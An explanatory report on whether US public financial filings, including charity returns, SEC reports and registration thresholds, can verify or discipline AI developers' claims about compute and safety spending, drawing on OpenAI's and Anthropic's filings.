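# Whether mandated public financial disclosure disciplines AI developers

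## What public filings are and how they are meant to discipline

Mandated financial disclosure is a legal duty to publish accounts. Certain organisations, such as large charities and companies with shares on a stock exchange, must submit a document called a public filing to a public agency, in a format the government sets, and let anyone read it. The United States has run two big systems like this for decades, one for tax-exempt organisations and one for companies that sell securities, such as shares and bonds, to the public. Both rest on the hope that managers will behave better if outsiders can read their accounts.

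AI developers make many claims that outsiders can't check directly. A developer may announce how much compute it has (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, counted in chips, chip-hours, operations or dollars), how much money it spends, and how much of either goes towards making its systems safe. Outsiders might use filings to test these claims, and developers who expect a test might act differently. Whether either happens depends on who files which form and what happens to them if they lie.

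### Form 990, the charity return

Form 990 is the yearly return that most US tax-exempt organisations send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025) require an organisation to file the full form if it took in at least $200,000 during the year or held at least $500,000 in assets at the end of it. Smaller organisations can send a shorter form or, below $50,000 in receipts, a brief electronic notice. Churches are exempt, and private foundations file a different form.

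The full form has twelve parts and many additional schedules. The filer states its mission and describes its three largest programs, with the cost of each. It then divides all its spending into programs, management and fundraising. The share spent on programs is called the program ratio, which donors often treat as a measure of how good a charity is. The filer also lists what it pays its directors, officers and best-paid employees, and names its related organisations, such as a company it controls.

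Almost all of this is public. The IRS and the organisation must both give the completed form to anyone who asks, though most filers may withhold their donors' names. Few people need to ask, because the charity-data website GuideStar has information on more than 1.8 million nonprofits, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Federal Compliance*. The IRS warns filers that the form is some readers' only source of information about the organisation.

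An officer signs the return under penalties of perjury, but no accountant has to audit it. The filer only ticks a box to show whether it obtained audited financial statements for the year. Some states do require an audit; Minnesota's requirement starts at $750,000 of annual revenue. A more serious weakness for AI is that each legal entity files separately and, with a few exceptions, may not include another organisation's figures.

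Every figure in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 may well be right, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about what OpenAI spends on AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a charity, and the charity still controlled the commercial companies in 2023. Sam Altman signed the return in November 2024, more than ten months after the year had ended. It reports two employees and total expenses of $2,866,846, of which $2,675,937 went on programs, a high program ratio of 93%. It also lists the GPT-4 model and a good deal of safety research among the charity's accomplishments, achieved "through its control of the OpenAI for-profit entities". The cost of that work is recorded in those entities' accounts. A ticked box indicates that an auditor examined the group's consolidated accounts, but the form doesn't include them.

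### Securities filings

Congress built the other system after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new securities. Before a company first sells shares to the US public, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which contains a prospectus describing the business, its finances, its managers and the ways an investor could lose money. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers what happens after securities are sold, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. A company with continuing duties under the 1934 Act is called a reporting company, whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. Many private companies do not have those duties, including some of the AI developers most relevant to this report.

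A reporting company files a Form 10-K with audited accounts each year and a Form 10-Q with unaudited accounts after each of the first three quarters. Between these reports, it files a Form 8-K when certain important events occur, generally within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) likens the 8-K to a breaking news bulletin. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others, such as a cyberattack, require one only if the company judges them important enough.

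In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead of the quarterly 10-Q, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). It was still a proposal in late November, when a group of Wharton professors argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

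The legal term for "important enough" is materiality. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding what to do. For events that may never happen, the Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. A 5% chance of a $10 billion loss has an expected cost of $500 million, so it can matter more than a certain loss of $50 million. There is no numerical cut-off, so even a small sum can be material if, for example, it turns a reported loss into a profit.

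This materiality test has two weaknesses. First, the company makes the initial judgment about what is material, and companies prefer to report good news. Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 Form 8-K filings about AI and found around two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive. AI may have mostly brought these companies good news, but investors shouldn't expect companies to volunteer bad news in their filings. Second, the test is based on what matters to investors, so a danger to the public counts only to the extent that it might harm the company through a lawsuit, a fine or lost business.

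Unlike the charity return, a public company's annual accounts are tested by an independent accounting firm, which gives its opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. That opinion covers the financial statements and their notes, but not the many pages of prose around them, where the company describes its strategy, technology and intentions. The auditor does little more with those pages than check them for conflicts with the accounts.

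If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, buyers of the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, the underwriting banks and, over the audited accounts, the auditor, unless these defendants show that they took proper care. For a false 10-K or press release, investors usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and have to prove intent or recklessness. The SEC can also bring its own cases. Chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify the 10-K and 10-Q, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Investors have used these rules to challenge claims about AI. Strauss and colleagues count 7 securities class actions over allegedly misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024, and 12 in 2025 up to the autumn. A company that never mentions a subject is usually not liable for the omission, unless a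 rule requires disclosure or the omission makes something else it said misleading.

### From a published figure to changed conduct

Disclosure rules require a company only to publish. Any change in its conduct has to come from other people's reactions. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account of how this happens. It examines eight American disclosure systems, from corporate accounts to nutrition labels, and describes an "action cycle". In this cycle, a rule forces an organisation to publish something new. Users notice the information, factor it into a decision they were already making, and act differently. The organisation notices the change, works out the reason, and changes what it does.

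Fung and colleagues' most successful example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, which since 1997 has made restaurants display an inspector's grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade when they choose where to eat. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. Several states also ordered hospitals to disclose medical errors, but they judged the results ineffective. It takes an expert to tell an error from bad luck, few people witness one, and patients go where their doctor sends them regardless.

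Restaurant and hospital disclosures differ in whether the information fits into what people already do. Users have to find it valuable and understandable, and it has to reach them when they are deciding. The same applies to the organisation receiving the users' reaction, which it has to distinguish from everything else that affects its sales. Most schemes struggle to meet at least one of these conditions. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) later studied eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

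Managers can also act on the reaction they expect, before anyone responds to a filing, but only if they believe somebody would respond. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. So a filing may have had an effect even if the public didn't visibly respond to it.

The action cycle starts with information that already exists, and its designers mostly assume that it is accurate. For AI developers that assumes too much. The full chain has six links:

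1. The organisation that holds the information has to file.
2. The figure has to measure the thing that people care about.
3. The figure has to be true.
4. Users have to take it into their decisions.
5. The organisation has to notice.
6. It has to change its conduct, and in the right direction.

The chain works only if all six links hold. If each link has a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain works only about 26% of the time. If one link's chance falls to one in ten, the figure drops to about 3%, and it would be no higher than 10% even if the other five links were certain to hold.

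### One claim, followed through

Take an invented developer that announces: "we spend a fifth of our compute on safety."

If the developer is a private company with no duty to report, the claim appears on its blog but not in a public filing. If a charity owns the developer, the charity's Form 990 covers the charity rather than the developer. The claim fits naturally in a filing only if the developer is itself a reporting company, and even then no standard line in the 10-K calls for it, so the developer would have to volunteer it.

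If a developer says it uses a fifth of its compute for safety, the meaning of that figure depends on what it counts as compute and as safety. Suppose it uses 100 units of compute in a year, with 70 for answering customers' queries, 20 for training new models and 10 for research experiments. If two of those ten research units go to safety experiments, that is a fifth of its research compute but only 2% of its total compute, and the developer has a reason to quote the larger figure. The definition of "safety" can also change the result. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but also makes it easier to sell to customers such as banks. Counting that work as safety could multiply the figure without any extra experiments.

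The figure must also be true on its own definition. Company staff must label each job on the chip cluster as safety work or not, and nobody outside the company sees the labels. If the true figure were 12%, the audit probably wouldn't reveal it, because the figure appears in the filing's text rather than in the accounts. An investor who found out could sue, but would first have to persuade a court that the difference between the stated and true figures was material.

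Shareholders are the readers with the most at stake in a 10-K. Compute used for safety experiments doesn't serve paying customers, so a shareholder who learns that the real share is 2% might well be pleased. Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that have effects from effective policies, whose effects serve their purpose. Their example is a shopper who reads the new nutrition label and buys the biscuits with fewer calories and more saturated fat. A safety figure that sends investors towards the developer with the lowest share would likewise have an effect without serving its purpose. Other readers, such as customers, legislators or job applicants, might push for a higher share, if they read 10-Ks.

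Even if customers and job candidates object to what a developer's filing says about safety compute, the developer still has to connect a lost contract or a refused job offer with that one sentence, when people have many other reasons for walking away. If it does make the connection, it has easier options than moving chips to safety work, such as redefining safety or deleting the sentence the next year. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) warn that organisations can raise the published measure without changing the underlying outcome. They advise governments to look for other tools where no agreed measure exists, and none exists for safety compute.

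### The case for disclosure and the case against it

The basic argument for disclosure is that it lets others check what otherwise only the company would know. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, apply this argument to AI and argue that auditors, banks, journalists and securities lawyers all rely on facts revealed in filings. Journalists and rivals can investigate, but only a government can compel companies to answer, and to do so in the same format on the same date.

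Filings also discipline companies through liability. It is easier to hold a company to a sentence in a filing than to a vague boast on a podcast, because the sentence has fixed wording, a date and a signature. Years later, someone can use a leaked memo or a supplier's accounts to show that it was false, and collect damages. The lawyers who draft filings therefore strike out claims that the company can't support. The system doesn't need many readers, because if a few analysts spot a problem and sell, the share price falls for everyone, including managers who hold stock options.

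By contrast, two law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), concluded in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure rules chronically fail. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three states and surveyed the research on whether such rules work. Their explanation is a longer version of the six links. Lawmakers must pick the right information and describe it well, disclosers must interpret the rule and comply in good faith, and recipients must read, understand and use the result. They call this "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Summarizing the later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

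Advocates of AI filings should worry about the harm that mandated disclosure can do. Compliance has large fixed costs, which burden small competitors most. A formally correct disclosure can also protect the discloser, because a court may be less willing to strike out a harsh contract term that the customer saw and signed. And legislators who have passed a disclosure law may consider the job done and avoid the harder, more contentious work of regulating conduct.

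Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique of mandated disclosure applies less to corporate accounts than its rhetoric suggests. They exclude most securities law because experts are its main readers, and much of their evidence concerns borrowers and patients overwhelmed by paperwork. A fund manager reading a 10-K is not in that position, though a small donor reading a Form 990 may be. They also doubt that watchdog groups need mandates, since such groups can get the information anyway, often by testing the product. That is a fair point about household appliances, but nobody outside an AI company can test how it allocated its chips last year.

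Other scholars think the attack goes too far even within its own subject. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* accuses the two professors of ignoring many cases where disclosure seems to work. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* argues that a rule meant to help people choose among existing products should be judged differently from one meant to make sellers improve their products.

### Checking a claim and changing conduct

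Verifying a claim in an AI filing means establishing whether it is true, whereas disciplining the organisation means changing what it does. Verification needs only the first three links and one competent reader. Discipline normally needs all six links, or at least managers who expect the last three to hold.

A filing can therefore be excellent evidence and still fail to discipline the developer. The hypothetical developer could file an accurate, audited figure every year showing that 2% of its compute goes to safety work, but if readers believed the figure and did nothing, the allocation would stay the same. A disclosure requirement can also change a developer's behavior without producing good evidence. A developer that fears exposure might move compute to safety work before it files anything, then publish a figure so loosely defined that no outsider could confirm it.

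Research on pollution suggests how disclosing an accurate figure might change conduct. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, which reviews case studies of mandatory environmental disclosure rules, reports that such rules often fail to change behaviour. It also reports that neither persuasion nor economic pressure drives the changes that do occur, and that the most promising rules work through legal mechanisms. For the invented developer, a law or contract might make the fifth a binding minimum, and the filing would then serve as proof of the breach.

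## Which AI developers must file and when

US law requires an AI developer to publish its accounts if it sells securities to the public, has a large number of shareholders, or is a charity. No US law requires this because a company develops AI. What the public can learn about a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) therefore depends largely on how it raises money. By late 2026, most of the large American frontier developers filed with the SEC, and OpenAI was the main exception.

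### Developers that file with the SEC

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on 1 June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November. It is now a reporting company and must file all the usual forms. If its financial year follows the calendar, its first annual report (10-K) is due by the end of March 2027 and its first quarterly report (10-Q) in mid-May. Until then, its prospectus is the main public source for its accounts.

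A newly listed company can omit the usual assessment of its internal controls, the procedures that keep its books accurate, from its first 10-K. That leaves a gap for anyone who wants to know how Anthropic divides the cost of a chip cluster between research and serving customers, because the company would use those procedures to determine the split.

SpaceX listed in June 2026, four months after it merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Its 10-Qs for the second and third quarters were due in August and November. SpaceX's audited accounts now include xAI's costs alongside those of its rocket and satellite internet businesses.

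Readers can learn more or less about AI from a mixed company like this depending on its segments, the lines of business whose results it reports separately. US accounting rules base segments on how top management reviews the business, and generally require separate figures for a segment that reaches a tenth of the company's revenue, profit or assets. If the chief executive doesn't review AI as a separate business, the company doesn't have to report it as one.

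Alphabet, the parent of Google, has three segments: Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures. It reports the cost of developing its general AI models outside these segments, under "Alphabet-level activities", together with corporate overheads. Meta has two segments, and most of its AI spending falls in the one that contains Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Both companies have filed for well over a decade and publish audited totals for research and for capital spending, but their filings don't show the budget of either company's AI laboratory. Anthropic does little besides AI, so even its ordinary accounts show the finances of an AI developer.

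### OpenAI

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI took the first formal step towards a listing by confidentially submitting a draft registration statement to the SEC. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) put the company's value at around $852 billion at the time. SEC staff review the draft in private, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish it until 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. If OpenAI drops the listing before then, the public may never see the draft.

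OpenAI's executives have since postponed its IPO. In June the company said it had plans that were "likely easier as a private company", the Washington Examiner reported. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026, citing safety and calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

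Kitson describes talks on a private funding round of around $30 billion, at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, which OpenAI wants partly as a reserve in case its listing is delayed. Raising that much privately would let OpenAI put off its first 10-K for years.

OpenAI's commercial business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls it through the power to appoint its directors. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. The foundation must still file a Form 990 with the IRS, but that return leaves out the company's income and spending, as it did in 2023.

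The return is also slow. A charity whose year ends in December must file by mid-May and can get an automatic extension to mid-November. A grant the foundation makes in January 2026 might not appear until November 2027, 22 months later. State AI safety laws put separate duties on OpenAI, but those cover safety documents and incidents rather than financial accounts.

### Other private and foreign developers

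A private American developer without a parent charity generally publishes no accounts. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has shares on the New York Stock Exchange, so it files an annual report with the SEC on Form 20-F, but it doesn't have to file quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek have no US-listed shares and file nothing with the SEC.

The United States requires unusually little financial disclosure from private companies. In Britain, almost every limited company must file accounts at a public registry, whether or not it sells shares to the public. DeepMind Technologies, the British company that Google bought in 2014, has filed there for years, so outsiders could read its yearly staff costs, which Alphabet's 10-K did not report. DeepMind's accounts leave out whatever its parent pays for elsewhere, including most of the chips, but Britain's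 experience shows that a country can require accounts from private companies without ruining them.

### How section 12(g) lets a giant stay private

Section 12(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1964, can require a large company to file 10-Ks and 10-Qs even if its shares never trade on an exchange. Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* explains that the rule originally applied to companies with 500 shareholders and more than $1 million in assets.

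The old rule compelled Google and Facebook only to report their finances publicly, though Strauss and colleagues write that it compelled them to go public. A company that has to publish its accounts has lost one of the main advantages of staying private, so it may as well list. Mark Zuckerberg would have preferred to wait, according to the Venture Capital Journal's *The “Facebook Problem,” Secondary Market Trading and the 500 Shareholder Rule*, but Facebook's IPO was inevitable.

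The JOBS Act, which became law in April 2012, a month before Facebook listed, made it much easier to stay private. A company now works out whether it must register as follows:

1. On the last day of its financial year, it checks whether it has more than $10 million in total assets. Any frontier developer does.
2. It counts its "holders of record", which roughly means the names on its share register. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that pools many investors' money to buy one stake, is a single name.
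3. It removes people who received their shares as pay, provided that the shares were exempt from registration. Carlton Fields' *JOBS Act Eases Requirements* reads this as covering current and former employees, but not the people to whom they pass on their shares.
4. It checks whether 2,000 holders remain, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors include most institutions and anyone with an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in wealth besides their home.
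5. If it has reached either number, it must register with the SEC within 120 days of the end of the year, and the regular reports follow.

Congress had a sensible reason for the third step in 2012, when few people were thinking about trillion-dollar start-ups. Start-ups often pay staff in shares, and each employee might be registered as a separate holder. As the law firm Gibson Dunn points out, a company could therefore cross the threshold quickly and by accident.

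Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion. Its register lists 300 investment funds, 40 SPVs with 5,000 investors behind them, 6,000 employees who received shares as pay, and 400 wealthy people who bought shares from former staff. In total, 11,700 funds and people have money in the company. Under section 12(g), only the funds, the SPVs and the wealthy buyers count, which makes 740 holders. If all of them are accredited, the developer doesn't have to register. Before 2012, the employees would have counted too, bringing the total to 6,740, more than thirteen times the old limit.

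The count doesn't depend on valuation, so this company's would still be 740 if its value rose tenfold. The company can also keep the count down by refusing to let shareholders sell to new people, as many private companies do. If a company knows that an SPV exists mainly to get around the count, it must count the SPV's investors. But this is hard to prove, because SPVs also have ordinary uses, such as letting people pool money to meet a minimum investment.

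### Proposals for wider coverage

Strauss and colleagues propose a four-part plan, and the first three parts would improve the filings of companies that already report. First, the SEC would issue guidance on which AI events are material. Second, it would add an item on AI incidents to Form 8-K and a section on AI to Form 10-K, copying a 2023 rule on cyberattacks. An incident might be a faulty model that misprices loans, or the sudden loss of access to another company's model that a product depends on. In the 10-K section, a company would disclose who oversees AI, how it tests its systems, and which cloud or model suppliers it relies on. Third, the SEC would keep prosecuting companies that exaggerate their use of AI. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended similar guidance, according to Crowell's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial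 Intelligence* (2025).

None of that would apply to OpenAI, so the fourth part would reverse the 2012 changes. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors inside an SPV individually, narrow the exclusion for employees, and limit how much a company can raise privately before it has to report. A company might have to report once it has raised $1 billion over its lifetime, or once it has 250 shareholders.

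Any of these changes would require the invented company to file. Counting the people behind its SPVs raises its count from 740 holders to 5,700, and restoring the old limit of 500 would also be enough. The $1 billion cap is by far the strongest change because it applies however few shareholders a company has. Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, by Garfinkle's figure, so it would have passed the cap long ago, as would many private companies that have nothing to do with AI.

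Moini wants the duty to file a 10-K and 10-Q to depend on a company's valuation, revenue, number of employees or reach instead of its shareholder count. Moini's example is a company with 200 institutional shareholders and a $500 billion valuation. If those 200 were its only holders of record, it would have escaped even the 500-holder limit in force before 2012, so restoring that limit would not be enough. Under Moini's proposal, the company would have to file reports but would not have to list its shares on an exchange.

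The proposal names no thresholds, so it is hard to say whom it would cover. It also seems to need a new statute, although Moini presents it as a recalibration that does not. Congress wrote the holder counts into section 12(g), and adding a valuation trigger would require an amendment. The SEC can define "held of record", and amended its definition in 2016 to carry out the JOBS Act, so it could probably count the investors behind SPVs without new legislation.

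*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating AI developers based on how much they spend. Its illustrative rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A variant would count only spending on compute. The proposal is for safety regulation, with obligations that could range from transparency to something like nuclear licensing, and the paper doesn't discuss financial accounts. But Congress could use the same threshold to decide who must file a 10-K.

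Supporters of a spending threshold prefer it to the usual alternative of regulating any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the compute limit that California legislators had proposed that year. A compute threshold goes out of date whenever training methods change, whereas the list of companies spending billions changes slowly, and legislators can follow it without technical training.

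Of the three, a spending trigger fits the purpose best because it covers frontier developers regardless of who owns them and exempts small firms. But it is circular, since the government would need to know what a private company spends on AI to decide whether the company must disclose that spending. This hardly matters for a developer that spends $10 billion a year, because nobody could plausibly put the figure below $1 billion. A company near the threshold would have room to argue, especially about what it "plans" to spend.

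### Objections and replies

Securities filings would be a small expense for companies of this size, so the usual complaint about their cost is weak. If preparing the reports cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.08% of the $25 billion in annual revenue that Moini cites for a company on OpenAI's scale. Losing secrets to rivals could cost far more. For example, competitors would want to know how much computing capacity OpenAI has ordered and at what price. Existing rules partly address this by letting a company redact terms that are both immaterial and commercially sensitive when it files a contract, but these redactions make it harder for outsiders to check the company's claims about compute.

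Moini considers the objection that other large private companies, such as Cargill and Koch Industries, don't have to publish their accounts, and replies that AI developers are different because so many organisations depend on them. More than a million run on OpenAI's technology, Moini notes, and an outage in June 2025 disabled it for roughly 12 hours, breaking customer-service tools that other businesses had built on it. This dependence is a good reason to want information about frontier developers, but a poor defence of a trigger based on valuation or revenue, which would also cover Cargill and Koch. To act on Moini's reasoning, Congress would have to measure dependence directly or name the AI industry in the law.

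A filing rule that names the AI industry would have precedent. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the United States regulates banks and insurers as companies rather than product by product, because their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product dangerous. They think both reasons apply to AI.

A developer might also avoid filing by dividing its research among several companies so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and that banking and labour law both have tests for treating companies under common control as one. They also count only five to ten frontier firms in the United States, so a sudden split would be obvious. They say less about the possibility that a developer could label some of its research as product support, which is easier to do and would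 be hard for an outsider to disprove. A trigger based on all spending on compute would be harder to avoid this way, though it would also cover companies that run AI models without developing any.

Moving only its legal address abroad would not necessarily exempt a developer from filing like an American company. Under SEC rules, a company incorporated overseas must still do so if US residents hold most of its shares and at least one of the following is mostly in the United States: its executives, its assets or its management. To avoid this, a developer would have to move its people and data centres abroad or replace its American investors. Congress could also require any company that sells AI in the United States to file once its spending passes a threshold, although this would be difficult to enforce against a developer with no American assets.

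If dangerous capabilities become cheap, companies that spend far less than $1 billion will have them, and no threshold aimed at the largest developers will cover those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this gap, which may be the most serious one.

### Half-yearly reports

The SEC is currently moving to reduce disclosure requirements. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes the agency's review of corporate disclosure as the most searching in a generation. The SEC has proposed giving companies the option of half-yearly reports, applying the full set of disclosure rules to fewer companies, and repealing its climate rules.

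The option to report half-yearly would be open to every company that files a 10-Q, regardless of size, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). A company would choose it by ticking a box on the cover of its 10-K and could not switch back until its next 10-K, as Taft's *SEC Proposal on Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* explains. The SEC argues that the option would cut costs, free managers' time and encourage more companies to list.

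Investors' groups oppose the SEC's proposal on half-yearly reporting. The CFA Institute, which represents investment analysts, and two bodies for financial advisers warned that the change would widen information gaps, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). Comments prompted by a campaign aren't a representative sample, and the chairman has attributed the letters to a misunderstanding of the proposal. The group expected the SEC to go ahead anyway. The SEC has tried half-yearly reporting before and reversed the decision, according to Persson (2026) in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*. Quarterly reports have been required since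 1970.

The SEC's proposed option of half-yearly reporting would mainly delay AI data. A large established company has 40 days to file a 10-Q and would have the same time to file the new Form 10-S after the first half of the year. The second half would appear only in the 10-K, according to American Legal Blogger's *SEC Proposes Optional Semi-Annual Reporting Regime* (2026). If a company received a large order of chips on 1 July, the 10-Q that included it would be due by 9 November under the present rules, just over four months later. With half-yearly reports, the spending would first appear in the 10-K, due around 1 March, eight months after delivery. An 8-K might reveal the purchase sooner, but only if it fell under one of that form's items.

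By Moini's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from roughly $4 billion in mid-2025 to $19 billion by early 2026. At that pace, the oldest activity in a half-yearly report, by then eight months old, would date from when the company had about a fifth of its current revenue. A single six-month total also can't show whether spending jumped in the first three months or the last.

Many companies might keep reporting quarterly even if the SEC stops requiring it. When Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, fewer than 10% of companies stopped issuing the reports, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*. Analysts expect figures from Alphabet and Meta every three months, and a developer that needs to raise tens of billions of dollars has good reason to keep investors happy. But a voluntary quarterly update could be a press release with whichever figures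 the company likes, and a company is most tempted to skip one after a bad quarter. If the SEC adopts the rule unchanged before the end of March 2027, Anthropic could choose semiannual reporting on its first 10-K.

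## What filings show about compute and spending

Anthropic's prospectus is the best test so far of what a public filing can reveal about an AI developer, because the company does little besides AI and had never published accounts before. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on 26 October 2026, and the company amended it on 2 and 10 November. Before it became public, outsiders had to estimate Anthropic's compute spending from leaks, press releases and other companies' accounts.

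### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and recorded $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is 55 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue. The figure for 2025 was $1.60, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

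The first amendment to the filing added third-quarter figures. The table combines the first-half figures with third-quarter figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and the research firm Sacra.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.286 | 16.956 | 33.242 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 8.945 | 9.863 | 18.808 |
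| Operating loss | 0.693 | 0.567 | 1.260 |
| Loss from revaluing financing instruments | 72.388 | 21.936 | 94.324 |
| Net loss | 80.748 | 23.291 | 104.039 |

An outside accountant audited the figures for 2023 to 2025, but nobody has audited those for 2026.

About 90% of the $80.7 billion net loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares. If those shares become worth $3 billion, the company owes the investor something worth $3 billion, so it records a $2 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. This kind of loss grows as the company's prospects improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the same point and puts first-half cash flow at positive $3.9 billion. The operating loss of $693 million is a much better guide to how the business was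 doing.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, cites an estimate from the S-1 that less than a third of the company's first-half compute spending went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts that cost at $2.4 billion, which is 27% of the total and leaves about $6.5 billion for research and everything else. Kahn also puts research compute at $9.7 billion, which can't be right because it exceeds the whole compute expense. That figure may be the entire research budget, including salaries.

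The reported total for compute spending is more trustworthy than the split between research and serving customers. The total has to agree with suppliers' invoices, but the split depends on how the company allocates shared costs. The same chips can serve customers by day and run experiments at night, and only Anthropic's staff see the logs. A developer that wants its product to look profitable has a reason to label compute as research. If Anthropic had reclassified $1 billion from serving customers to research, the compute cost of serving them would have dropped from 15% of revenue to 9%, with no change in the total.

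Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Part of the rise in spending therefore came from higher prices, which anyone estimating Anthropic's chip use from its spending would need to account for.

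Anthropic didn't owe the SEC a separate 10-Q for the third quarter, since the amended prospectus already covered it.

### How accurate the leaks were

Leaked figures for Anthropic's revenue were nearly right. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which collected press reports before the filing, put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion. Subtracting the second quarter from the filed half-year figure gives $4.73 billion. For the second quarter, Anthropic had reportedly told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit. Revenue was $11.6 billion, 6% above the projection, and operating profit was $974 million, 74% above. Operating profit is the small difference between revenue and costs, so a modest error in projecting either one causes a large percentage error in profit.

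For 2025, the research group Epoch AI relied on a leaked Anthropic projection of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Filed revenue was $4.6 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The filed net loss of $42 billion is not directly comparable with the leaked loss, because it includes the revaluation of financing instruments. Compute at 160% of revenue would be roughly $7.4 billion, well within the costs of about $9.7 billion that the leaked figures imply.

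Leaked figures were far less accurate about future spending. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* repeated an internal projection of $80 billion in cloud costs through 2029. Anthropic recorded $18.8 billion of compute costs in the first nine months of 2026 and has another $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations due in the year after September 2026, so it will probably pass $80 billion in 2027. Anthropic may well have believed the projection when it leaked, but its minimum purchase commitments then grew almost fivefold in six months, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion.

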